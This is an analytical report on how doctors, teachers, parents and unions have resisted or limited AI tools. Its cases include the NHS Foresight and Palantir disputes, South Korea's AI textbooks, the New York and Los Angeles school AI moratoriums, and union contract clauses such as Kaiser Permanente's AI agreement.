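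GPs were already free to reject the software's suggestions, so switching it off mainly removed a nudge. Whether patients lost out depends on how the nudge affected prescribing. Suppose a board's GPs write 10,000 prescriptions a month for a £20 drug when an identical one costs £5. Without the prompts, the board could waste up to £150,000 a month that it could have spent on other patients. If the cheaper drug is slightly worse, or its packaging confuses people who are used to the old one, some of the extra spending would benefit patients. England publishes prescribing data for every practice, so researchers could settle much of this by comparing practices that switched off the software with similar ones that didn't, but they would first need a record of which practices switched it off.

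### The Foresight model

GPs are also legally responsible for their patients' records, which helped them stop an AI project in 2025. Researchers at two London universities were training a model called Foresight on records from about 57 million people in England. Foresight uses a patient's past medical events to predict what will happen to them next. NHS England had removed names and addresses from the records and kept the data in a secure system. GPs had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19.

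The joint committee of the BMA and the RCGP asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. David Wrigley, a BMA leader, told Pulse that GPs had not known the data was training an AI model. NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. RCGP (2025) put the college's concerns on record on 4 June, after the trade press had reported the story. In July 2026, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as paused.

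The committee asked for a pause and got one, so the link between the request and the pause is about as clear as at Cedars-Sinai. The result is less clear, because the pause did not set a new rule about who may use GP records for AI. The news site MediFormatica reported that in November 2025 the government was planning to let researchers use pandemic data for work unrelated to Covid, despite doctors' concerns. The draft rule's title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it covers only people who have agreed to take part in a study. Foresight was not limited to such people.

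No doctor was using Foresight to treat anyone yet, so clinical judgment was not at stake. The objection was about permission and would have applied even if the model's predictions had been perfect, which is also the best argument that patients lost something. Foresight was meant to help clinicians and planners predict health outcomes, and a model trained on a whole country's data might have picked up rare patterns that don't show up in smaller datasets. But *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) quotes experts who warned that even anonymized records can contain enough detail to identify someone. If people lose trust and withdraw their records, later research suffers too. The researchers built Foresight on Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model that is now badly out of date, so if they resume, they would probably do better to start again with a newer one.

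### The Palantir platform

The largest of these disputes is as much about the company supplying the tool as about the tool itself. In November 2023, NHS England awarded a contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by the US firm Palantir. The group's Federated Data Platform connects data that hospitals hold in separate systems, so that staff can, for example, schedule operations or manage waiting lists. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the NHS committed itself only to the first three years, until March 2027. It could then extend the contract in stages to a maximum of seven years. Campaigners called the option to stop in 2027 the break clause.

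The BMA resolved in 2025 to campaign against Palantir and to draw up guidance for members on their rights to refuse its products. That October, NHS England used its planning guidance to tell the trusts that run NHS hospitals to sign up to Palantir's platform. A minister later told Parliament that the NHS had not formally mandated it. In February 2026, the BMA cited Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and said that doctors should explore refusing to use the platform for anything other than direct patient care, according to Digital Health's *BMA calls for NHS doctors to reject using the FDP*. The BMJ's *Palantir* (2026) reports that in March a coalition that included unions asked every hospital in England to ignore the instruction to sign up.

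Most trusts signed anyway. By June 2026, 168 trusts and 24 groups of care boards had joined, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. But Marsden (2026), in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*, describes widespread reluctance across hospitals to use the software, and notes that officials had warned that Palantir's political reputation would affect uptake. Some of the reluctance was not political. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs that some organizations, including his own, already had part of what the platform offered.

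By the autumn, two parliamentary committees and 112 MPs wanted the government to use the break clause, but it declined on 16 November 2026. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the contract will run for two more years and the search for a replacement will start in the second half of 2027. The health minister, James Frith, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the new contract would emphasize open standards. He did not say whether Palantir could bid for it.

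Palantir welcomed the government's decision to end the contract in 2029. The Doctors' Association UK (*Palantir*, 2026), a campaign group of frontline doctors, called it a missed opportunity, and its coalition wants hospitals to stop using the platform now. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) said the decision could be a big step forward and credited pressure from campaigners, MPs and NHS staff. The contract could have lasted until March 2031, so its opponents may have shortened it by two years, but they failed to end it in 2027.

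It is hard to say how much of that is due to doctors. Frith's stated reasons were to avoid depending on one supplier and being locked into one technology. Those reasons are closer to the arguments in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) than to the BMA's objection to Palantir's work on immigration enforcement. Doctors probably helped make the contract harder to defend politically, but MPs seem to have supplied the arguments the government used. The tender documents in 2027 will be the first real test of what the campaign won. If they require hospitals' data and software to work with other suppliers' products, the terms will have changed even if Palantir wins again.

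The platform mostly handles scheduling and planning, so it never posed much risk to doctors' clinical judgment. A boycott could still harm patients by slowing scheduling and lengthening waits, particularly at hospitals with poor computer systems. Doctors at a well-equipped city hospital may give up very little by refusing the platform. Hennessy said that organizations relying on spreadsheets and paper gained the most from it, and agreed that they were also the most likely to end up locked in.

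The size of that loss is unknown. In April 2026 the government said the platform was significantly exceeding its forecast benefits, but Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, told the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that nobody could be sure without a study of what would have happened anyway. Shorter waiting lists can mislead, because the software can remove people who have died or already been treated without anyone else being seen sooner. NHS England has commissioned a £700,000 independent evaluation. Its findings are due in 2029, the year the platform's contract ends, according to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026). The NHS may therefore have to choose the next supplier before it knows whether the platform helped patients.

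## Case histories of teachers' opposition to AI in schools

Teachers are in a weaker position to refuse a tool than the doctors at Cedars-Sinai were, because the school system usually chooses the software. Where authorities have taken AI out of classrooms, parents and politicians had usually called for its removal too, so it is hard to tell how much teachers contributed. Most of these disputes are about software that pupils use, but in Houston teachers sued over software that scored their own performance.

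### South Korea's AI textbooks

In June 2023, South Korea's education ministry set out a plan to make AI textbooks compulsory from March 2025. The software would track each pupil's level and pace, adjust the material to match, and give the teacher the data. The ministry would start with English, mathematics and computing for four year groups, then add most other subjects by 2028. It also hoped to make families less dependent on expensive private tutoring, according to *South Korea slows down on AI education*, an article from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation.

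The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports what state auditors later found. Over seven internal meetings, ministry officials decided to introduce the textbooks. They then held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings, but did not ask teachers, pupils or parents whether the textbooks should be introduced, when, or whether they should be compulsory. The ministry ran no pilot, and it invited publishers to submit textbooks about four months before giving them the technical standards, so publishers had to redesign their systems.

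*AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that preparations cost the public 1.41 trillion won (about $900 million) between 2023 and 2025. Publishers say they invested another 800 billion won. Subscriptions would have added to this, and the ministry expected them to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028. The ministry planned for regional education offices to pay these fees from their general grants and told them so without consulting them first, which gave the officials who ran those offices their own reason to object.

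### Who objected, and to what

A parents' petition against the AI textbooks gathered more than 56,000 signatures in May and June 2024, enough to send it to a parliamentary committee. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook Nearing Final Selection Faces Ongoing 'Hasty Implementation' Controversy* reports that the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union (KTU) demanded a halt that summer. In the autumn, the heads of the regional education offices asked the ministry to slow down.

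On 29 November 2024, the ministry dropped the AI textbooks planned for Korean language and for technology and home economics, and postponed those for social studies and science by a year, to 2027. The Asia Business Daily reported that this reflected concerns from the education field. Four days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his government fell apart. The November changes are therefore the best evidence that objections could influence the ministry while Yoon was still firmly in office. But the regional heads, who would have had to pay for the textbooks, had also asked for a slowdown.

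Surveys of teachers gave very different impressions depending on who ran them. The Asia Business Daily's *Complete Rejection of Yoon's Education Policy* reports results from a Seoul union's survey, its *Seeing the AI Textbook in Action* reports the ministry's results, and Financial News (2025) reports the publishers'.

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Teachers' Union, December 2024 | 555 teachers who had tried an online preview | 90% opposed the introduction |
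| KTU, December 2024 | 2,626 teachers | 98.5% said training had been insufficient |
| Education ministry, December 2024 | 356 teachers at an exhibition | Satisfaction rose after they watched demonstration lessons |
| State auditors, July 2025 | 513 English and mathematics teachers at schools that had adopted the textbooks | 85.5% had never used them or had stopped |
| Publishers, summer 2025 | Teachers who actively used the textbooks | More than 75% found them useful |

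The auditors had the least reason to want a particular answer, and they asked teachers about their use of the textbooks rather than their opinions of them. Their result is also compatible with the publishers' much more favorable one. If only 14.5% of teachers kept using the textbooks, and three quarters of active users found them useful, then about 11 of every 100 teachers were satisfied users.

The most common reason for not using the textbooks, cited by 53% in the auditors' survey, was that they were just digital copies of the paper ones and offered no great benefit. Unions and parents had campaigned on screen time, privacy and haste, but many teachers, like the Pennsylvania judges with their sentencing tool, had no use for the product. Not all the critics were against AI. The Seoul union, for example, complained that the textbooks' extra functions were worse than those of AI software that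 teachers already used.

The KTU and the Seoul union wanted the ministry to abandon the full rollout. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kyochong*, the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations instead asked for a period of voluntary use to test the textbooks' effects before deciding how widely to use them. The ministry then did something close to what the federation had asked.

### From compulsory to voluntary

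On 26 December 2024 the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, passed a bill that reclassified AI textbooks as "educational materials". Schools must adopt textbooks, which the state pays for as part of free education, but each principal decides whether to use educational materials, and the school has to fund them.

In January the ministry made the AI textbooks voluntary for one year. The acting president then vetoed the bill to reclassify them as educational materials, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook 'Educational Materials' Law Vetoed*, the ministry argued that reclassification would shift the cost to pupils and parents.

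The KTU's Gwangju branch presented the voluntary year as an achievement of citizens and teachers, but the auditors said the ministry changed its policy as opposition grew in the Assembly. The auditors' account deserves more weight because they had examined how the ministry reached its decisions and had no campaign to promote. The ministry may also have hoped that a voluntary year would make the bill look unnecessary. Teachers still had some influence, since opposition politicians were using their complaints and surveying them for more, but the more immediate pressure probably came from the Assembly, which was about to make the textbooks optional anyway.

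### Regional differences

Once schools could choose, adoption varied widely by region. The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts* gives figures for mid-February 2025. The first column includes schools that had only announced a plan to adopt, and the second covers those whose school committee had approved it.

| Region | Adopted or planned | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu | 98.3% | 52.1% |
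| Jeju | 68.3% | 42.3% |
| Gyeonggi | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Seoul | 24.4% | 6.4% |
| South Gyeongsang | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Sejong | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Whole country | 33.6% | 17.2% |

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation suggests that politics helps explain the regional differences in adoption. In Daegu, 75% of voters chose Yoon, while low-adoption regions such as Sejong and Gwangju are more liberal. But voters' politics can't be the whole explanation, because South Gyeongsang also voted for Yoon in 2022 and hardly any of its schools signed up.

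Local education offices probably mattered more. The KTU said that Daegu's office left the words "autonomous selection" out of its letter to schools and contacted school administrators to get the textbooks adopted. The union also said that many teachers on the subject councils that advise on textbooks opposed the AI textbooks, but principals cited the office's policy of full adoption. The Asia Business Daily's *Is AI Textbook 'Autonomous' Selection Justified?* describes how the union reported the city's education superintendent to the police for abuse of authority. The office denied forcing anyone.

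In late February, the KTU complained that the ministry had told officials it would cut special grants to regions where fewer than 15% of schools adopted the AI textbooks. Gwangju's superintendent said the cuts included a 50% reduction in money for digital tutors. According to The Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*, the ministry replied that it was only adjusting projects it had planned when the textbooks were compulsory, and that regions with more users needed more tutors.

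Teachers in Daegu probably weren't twelve times as keen on the textbooks as teachers in Sejong, so the gap in adoption is better evidence of what administrators wanted than of what teachers wanted. If the KTU's account of Daegu is right, teachers there objected through the proper channels and nearly every school signed up anyway.

The government had made the software the centrepiece of its education reform, but teachers could still choose not to use it. About a third of schools had adopted it when it launched in March 2025. From March to May, an average of 8.1% of pupils at those schools used it on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. If the adopting schools were of average size, fewer than 3% of pupils in the relevant classes across all schools used it that often.

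Refusal does not explain all of the low use. The Korea Herald reported at the launch that schools might need another week or two to register the textbooks and enter timetables. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* lists software glitches, factual errors and heavier workloads for teachers. Login records for Daegu alone would show whether pupils there used the textbooks more than pupils elsewhere. If they did not, the signatures the education office obtained had led to little teaching with the textbooks.

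### The August 2025 law

Yoon's removal led to an election in June 2025. The Democratic Party, which already controlled the Assembly, won. On 4 August it passed an updated version of the vetoed bill without the other parties' support, and AI textbooks lost their legal status. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that this removed the basis for publicly funding subscriptions. A computing teacher said it was now "almost impossible to use them in class."

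The change of government is the best explanation for the law. Teachers were already overwhelmingly critical in the unions' surveys in December, when the Assembly passed much the same bill, but a veto stopped it. By August, the main difference was that the president did not oppose the bill. If Yoon had stayed in office, he would probably have vetoed it too, and the ministry could have tried again to make the textbooks compulsory in 2026.

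Teachers' refusal may still have made the law easier to pass, because it is harder for a government to abolish something pupils use every day, and most of these pupils had never logged in. The auditors didn't publish their usage figures until December 2025, four months after the vote, so politicians would have been relying on what schools told them and on the adoption rate, which had stalled at around 30%.

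Publishers predicted that use would collapse. The head of one told The Asia Business Daily (*AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*) that at most 3% of schools would pay for the textbooks on their own, since a subscription might rise from around 50,000 won a year per textbook to nearly 100,000. According to a later figure from Privacy International, use fell less sharply, from 37% of schools to under 20%. Some schools had already secured a budget for the second semester, so the decline may have continued.

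More than ten publishers sued the ministry in June 2026 for about 200 billion won in damages. They have also filed a constitutional complaint against the law, but expect to wait at least two years for a ruling. If they win either case, skipping a pilot will have cost the state even more money. The AI textbooks had not returned by the summer of 2026. South Korea's Ministry of Education (2026) announced that August that serving teachers would write textbooks for 16 AI-related courses, for use from March 2028, but these will teach pupils about AI.

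It is hard to say whether pupils lost anything, because the textbooks were never piloted and nobody knows whether they improved learning. The chair of the publishers' textbook committee complained that politicians had thrown them away before finding out. He also argued that AI lessons would now be available only to families who could pay for them privately, which is the inequality the project was meant to reduce. Pupils probably lost little with the 2025 version, given how few of them opened it. They could lose a lot if the episode makes the government reluctant to try today's much better tutoring software.

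### New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts have each restricted AI twice, and the first restrictions did not last. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. By May, New York's schools chancellor wanted to "embrace" the chatbot's potential. By August, Los Angeles was considering more permissive rules.

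New York tried again in March 2026 with draft guidance that sorted uses of AI by risk into traffic-light categories. It put nearly all use by pupils in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. After a backlash, the district shelved the draft in June, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". The district paused software purchases over the summer.

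On 2 September, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children. Later that day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on AI use on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Los Angeles had limited screen time earlier in the summer but had no specific rules on AI. Campaigners who had come to a committee meeting to ask for a ban had to rewrite their speeches on the spot, and one said that "perhaps our work here is done" (Education Week, 2026). The announcement also surprised some Los Angeles officials.

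New York's policy leaves a good deal of AI in place. The table draws on New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the mayor's announcement, and *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC.

| Who | Not allowed | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils up to 8th grade | Any software in which pupils use generative AI | Assistive technology for disabled pupils, and necessary tools for those learning English |
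| High school students | Companion chatbots, and general ones such as ChatGPT | Two 45-minute lessons about AI, supervised use in career courses, and five pilot tools for up to 50,000 students |
| Teachers and other staff | AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions on placement, promotion and graduation | AI for planning lessons, translating, writing messages and administrative tasks |

Within days, the policy had affected more than 38 classroom programs, by Hidalgo's count. The district had dropped some and was having the AI features of others switched off. Schools were less sure of the details, and Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that the list of affected tools was still uncertain just before term began. In late November, the district's website still described the policy in these terms. A coalition that includes educators, parents, union partners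 and elected officials is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

### Who won New York's moratorium

Hidalgo credits parents for the policy, as does Kelly Clancy, the founder of Parents for A.I. Caution, who told The New York Times that it exists because parents across the city spoke out. The sequence of events supports this. The district published a permissive draft in March, parents and others attacked it, and the chancellor conceded that it was wrong before he replaced it with a much stricter policy. The district says the policy reflects feedback it received that spring from families, educators and students. Hidalgo's claim that the March draft "restricted nothing" goes too far, however, since the draft did rank uses by risk.

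When the AI Moratorium Coalition launched in autumn 2025, it included teachers from a rank-and-file caucus of the United Federation of Teachers, the city's teachers' union. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem who belongs to both the coalition and the caucus, said he was "overall very pleased" with the result. But the coalition objects to the high school pilots, the limited restrictions on staff use, and the lack of any measures for judging the tools.

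The role of the union's leaders is less clear. The mayor's announcement quotes twelve other elected officials and the head of a technology trade group, but no union leader. A press office chooses whom to quote, so this is weak evidence that the leaders were not involved.

Elected officials had the power to decide. A majority of the City Council had endorsed a pause, and its education committee had held a hearing on AI in schools. Politicians were responding to voters as much as to teachers, which may be why the ban covers what worries parents most. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to ban generative AI from the city's schools for three years. They presumably expect the pledge to win votes.

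The Los Angeles case provides little evidence about whether campaigning caused the ban there. Parents and teachers had campaigned for restrictions, but the ban came unexpectedly, on the same day as New York's. Officials may have responded to the campaigners, copied New York, or both. Emails and drafts from before 2 September could show which.

The New York policy protects teachers' judgment in some areas and restricts it in others. The rules on staff use leave grading and decisions about pupils to people. But the March draft would have let each teacher decide whether to use AI with a class, and the moratorium takes that decision away from everyone who teaches eighth grade or below. Any of them who had found a good use for AI in class lost it because other teachers and many parents objected. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, warned that sweeping bans could deprive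 children with special needs and those learning English of some useful tools, though New York exempts many such tools.

Teachers have reason to worry about students' use of AI. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know. Walker also notes that some studies found that personalized AI tutors improve learning. A ban on all student-facing generative AI covers both these tutors and essay-writing chatbots, although they are very different products.

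New York could use the year to find out which products help. Each high school may run the pilots in at most five classes. If more classes apply than there are places, the district could choose among them by lottery and, at the end of the year, compare students' results in the classes that got places with results in those that didn't. The district has promised only "a limited evaluation plan". Without such a comparison, the coalition will have to base its April report on opinions, much as people did in the debate before the moratorium.

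The 2023 reversals suggest that the new bans could also be short-lived, but the restrictions now have organized supporters. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to any attempt to roll them back, and DeAngelis says he has been surprised by how quickly the movement grew over the past year.

### Unions on both sides

US teachers' unions disagree about how far to accept AI. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which has 117,000 members, wants a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI from preschool through high school. To help local branches pursue one, its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* provides sample requests for information about a district's software, a sample demand to bargain, and draft resolutions for school committees. One branch, the Somerville Educators' Union, goes further and demands an immediate pause on all use of generative AI, including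 by staff, until the district has agreed to contract terms and a policy for students.

The toolkit openly lists lost jobs and heavier workloads for teachers among the dangers of AI, along with harm to pupils' thinking and privacy. Protecting teachers and protecting pupils can conflict, for instance if a district offered to guarantee every teacher's job but still gave chatbots to seven-year-olds.

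The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two national teachers' unions, chose to work with the AI industry. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, was a partner, but members of the affiliate's rank-and-file caucus were soon campaigning for a moratorium in the same city. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a teacher can plan lessons with AI and still want to keep it away from children. New York's policy makes that distinction. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, also called her May 2026 speech on teaching in the AI era *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, which suggests she does not favor more screen use.

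But the partnership could weaken the union's bargaining position. AI companies that pay for training benefit when teachers use their products, and a union that depends on the money may find it harder to recommend against them. One test is whether the academy ever teaches its trainees that a sponsor's product is unsuitable for some task.

Australia's national testing authority planned to have software mark the essays in NAPLAN, its school tests. In 2017 the New South Wales Teachers Federation commissioned a report from Les Perelman, a writing expert formerly at MIT, who argued that such software could not judge the quality of an argument and that students could learn to fool it. Australia's education ministers had dropped the plan by the end of January 2018. The timing suggests that the report helped, but some state ministers already disliked the tests for other reasons. Perelman's criticism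 applied to the marking software of 2017. Today's language models can follow an argument, so any new proposal would have to be assessed separately.

### When the supplier objects

A school district that bans AI still depends on companies that build AI into other products. Walker gives the example of Google's Gemini, which can appear when students search on school Chromebooks. If the supplier doesn't let the district turn such a feature off, the district has to block the whole product or let its own rule be broken.

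In November 2026, the two national teachers' unions in the US accused Google of forcing schools to adopt AI. *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), from the global federation Education International, describes a reported decision by the company to make schools adopt its AI tools if they want to keep using its search and education services. The American Federation of Teachers called this an "all-or-nothing" choice, and the National Education Association said that schools "should never be forced to use AI."

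These descriptions come from Google's critics, and they leave some doubt about what the terms are. The AFT also complained that Google "bans access to its tools altogether", which sounds more like withdrawing services from schools that won't take the AI than installing AI against their will. Google could simply want young users, or it could have a practical reason for such a rule. If a model is part of how search works, maintaining a separate version without it costs money, and the company may not want to be responsible for a filter that fails.

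The two unions differ over training, but if the reports are right, both want schools to decide. Individual members have little leverage, because Google loses no money when a teacher refuses to open Gemini. Large districts have more. New York and Los Angeles together have well over a million students, and each could require in its next contract that the supplier provide a version without student-facing AI. Smaller districts would need to buy jointly or get their state to set the same condition for all of them.

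## What union contracts say about AI

Teachers have no say in the contract between a school district and a software supplier, but their union negotiates a collective agreement with the district. Unions in universities, hospitals and Hollywood have begun to add clauses about AI to their agreements. A few of these clauses let an employee block a particular use of AI, while many only require the employer to tell the union about it.

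### Clauses ranked by strength

The table below orders these clauses from weakest to strongest by what an employer can still do while following them. The first example is from Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between a large US health system and a group of its unions. The others are from the AFT's AI toolkit (2026), which quotes university contracts as models for other unions.

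| Kind of clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" of new AI that monitors performance | Install the tool |
| Consultation | Brown University "will discuss with the Union" AI policies that affect postdocs' working conditions | Go ahead after the discussion |
| Joint committee | A committee at Heartland Community College will "make formal recommendations" on AI in teaching and grading | Reject the recommendations |
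| Professional judgment | Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan use AI to assist their work "at the discretion of the Employees" | Buy the tool, but not make staff use it |
| Job guarantee | Eastern Illinois University will lay nobody off "as a direct result of" generative AI | Use the tool, and cut jobs for other reasons |
| Veto | Michigan may not imitate an employee's voice or likeness "without the Employee's written consent" | Nothing, unless the employee agrees |

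This order reflects how much the employer gives up. It would be different if the aim were to keep people making the decisions, because a job guarantee alone would let software grade every essay as long as nobody lost their job over it. Eastern Illinois also promised that generative AI would support employees' expertise, "not replace it", but an arbitrator would have to decide which uses count as replacement.

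The words "direct result" leave another gap in the guarantee. A university that lays off staff after buying software can blame falling enrolment, and the union would have to prove that the software was the cause. Michigan's clause on professional judgment covers AI that assists employees, so it may not stop the university from having software catalogue a collection without a librarian.

Joint committees vary a great deal. Heartland must give its committee vendor contracts and details of data collection on request, so members can at least find out what a tool does. Oregon State University's committee has to meet only once a year, though the technology changes every few months. Under the librarians' contract at Miami University in Ohio, a committee meets to discuss a process for reviewing the effects of AI, and the university "may also consider" any guidelines the committee proposes.

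A contract can also limit AI without mentioning it. The contract at the City University of New York requires the person appointed to teach each course, online or in a classroom, to hold an instructional staff title, which anyone can check against a staff list. Illinois law similarly bars community colleges from using AI in place of a faculty member as the "sole source of instruction". The word "sole" might still let a college put one lecturer in charge of a very large course and leave most of the teaching to software.

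### How common they are

For *Negotiating Tech*, a UC Berkeley Labor Center inventory, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 US union contracts and included clauses on workplace technology from over 175 of them, or about a third. The national share could well be lower, since a researcher compiling examples has reason to look where she expects to find them. The share with a clause written for AI must be smaller, because the inventory covers all kinds of workplace technology.

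Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 US union members in early 2025. Of those members, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on software that manages or monitors workers. The most common clause required notice, which 23% reported, followed by an explanation of how the employer would use the data, at 18%. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data.

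But 42% did not know whether their contract had any of these clauses. If their contracts are like those of the people who did know, the true share with at least one clause is about two thirds. It is probably lower, because people can more easily remember that a contract has a clause than be sure that it doesn't.

The survey did not cover joint committees, professional judgment, job guarantees or vetoes. Kresge told the newsletter Technically that clauses now often focus on process, such as notice, information and a formal role in discussions. She also mentioned job protections and limits on surveillance. Vetoes are therefore probably rare. Notice is the only kind of clause with a usable estimate, which is about a quarter of union members.

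Members with older contracts were more likely to report a clause (51% for contracts negotiated in 2021 or earlier, compared with 36% for those from 2024 or 2025). Unions have bargained over technology for decades, and a clause about "technology" in general can cover a chatbot that the parties didn't foresee when they signed it. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause, after adjusting for sector and union.

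### The talks at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses and technicians. Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997. In 2025 they set up an AI subgroup with 17 representatives from each side, which met for more than 150 hours between May and August. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the subgroup's work.

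Before the talks, in late 2024, Kochan suggested to the Alliance's board, and then to a joint committee of managers and union leaders, that they create such a subgroup and involve workers in every stage of a technology, starting with the choice of problem. The parties created the subgroup and drew on his framework in the final text. During the talks, he and his colleagues only observed, except that he repeated his presentation once. They sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report. Because Kochan and his colleagues had reason to want the agreement to look good, the report's description of it as a "landmark" is less credible than its criticisms.

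The main dispute was over what "early involvement" meant. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when someone first decides what problem a tool should solve. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but thought that in some cases the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning. By then Kaiser would usually have chosen the tool. Managers said that the earlier decisions involve confidential matters and specialist knowledge, and that different parts of Kaiser buy technology separately. One manager warned that promising involvement at inception would lead to grievances because "inception" is so hard to define.

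Both sides can read the final wording as a win. Employees' input "will be incorporated" during the life of a technology, at stages that "may include" identifying the problem. Kaiser has to take input at some stage, but the text doesn't specify which one.

The two sides also argued over the word "override". Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make decisions and answer for them. The unions, which also represent staff without licences, asked how Kaiser would protect those workers' expertise when they had good reason to depart from a recommendation. The agreed text avoids "override". It says AI is to complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", with "professional practice" included for non-clinical staff. It also provides for "the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

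### What the unions got

The agreement creates a task force of five union and five management members. It will discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets and recommend how to develop and introduce it. Members may also raise concerns about AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. The text does not let the task force stop a purchase. But its discussions do not replace local bargaining, so the unions keep any existing rights to negotiate over a tool's effects.

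Kaiser also has more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which front-line staff and managers from one department meet to improve how it works. Under the agreement, these teams will get training in innovation and a better system for sharing ideas, so that they can propose uses for AI. This could help nurses who want a tool that management hasn't thought of, but it offers much less to a team that wants to get rid of one.

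The unions repeatedly asked for a full list of the AI that Kaiser already uses, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The unions also suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, without success. Few of the managers in the subgroup decided which technologies to buy, and some union members wondered who did. The faculty at Heartland Community College therefore got a stronger promise of information than 62,000 Kaiser employees did.

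Little of the discussion was about jobs because an older agreement already protects Kaiser workers against layoffs caused by technological change. If the unions had cared only about income, they would have had little reason to spend 150 hours on AI. But they also had their own interest in keeping people whose jobs AI transforms as union members.

### Whether the unions can enforce it

Wage talks broke down after the two sides settled the AI text in August 2025. The Alliance unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February, Kaiser announced that it would no longer bargain nationally. The AI text survived, but two accounts differ on where it ended up. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties added it to each local contract as an addendum.

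In March, however, the Oregon Federation of Nurses and Health Professionals (OFNHP, 2026) told its members that terms on wages, benefits and working conditions would move into local contracts, where the union could file grievances over them. Partnership programs, including "worker voice" in AI, would go into a separate Partnership Addendum.

According to the union, most of the AI text is outside the ordinary grievance procedure. The exception is probably the paragraph on monitoring, which sends disputes "exclusively" to the procedures in local contracts. If Kaiser secretly introduced AI to measure nurses' productivity, a union could file a grievance for lack of notice. A grievance that Kaiser had failed to "harness the expertise of frontline workers" would be much harder to pursue. That phrase comes from the opening statement of values, which Kochan and colleagues conclude does not set clear,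 enforceable guardrails.

The addendum may also be less secure than an ordinary contract. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), dated five days before the union's explanation, gave the addendum an initial term ending on 31 December 2026. The parties were to spend the months until then discussing how to rebuild their partnership. If they could not agree on a new term, the addendum would last as long as the partnership agreement. The proposal left the older agreement on job security in force, so Kaiser's workers are better protected against losing their jobs to AI than against having to work with a bad tool.

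### The advice nurses

In July 2026, seven current and former Kaiser nurses who advise patients by phone told The Markup (2026) that spending more than 15 minutes on a call routinely leads to criticism or a performance meeting. Call time also counts towards a monthly score. According to Piedmont Exedra, which carried the same story, the nurses said that software tries to predict each day whether they are being unproductive or answering too slowly, and that AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice.

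Seven people can't show how widespread this is, and they spoke as the California Nurses Association was starting talks on a new contract, when complaints are useful in bargaining. Kaiser could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often a long call leads to a meeting. After an earlier protest, Kaiser said it was giving nurses state-of-the-art tools that support its mission, according to Local News Matters. At the time, a nurse worried that AI would read a heart patient's message about chest pain as a refill request and send it to the pharmacy. Kaiser was responding to that protest, not to the complaints about call times.

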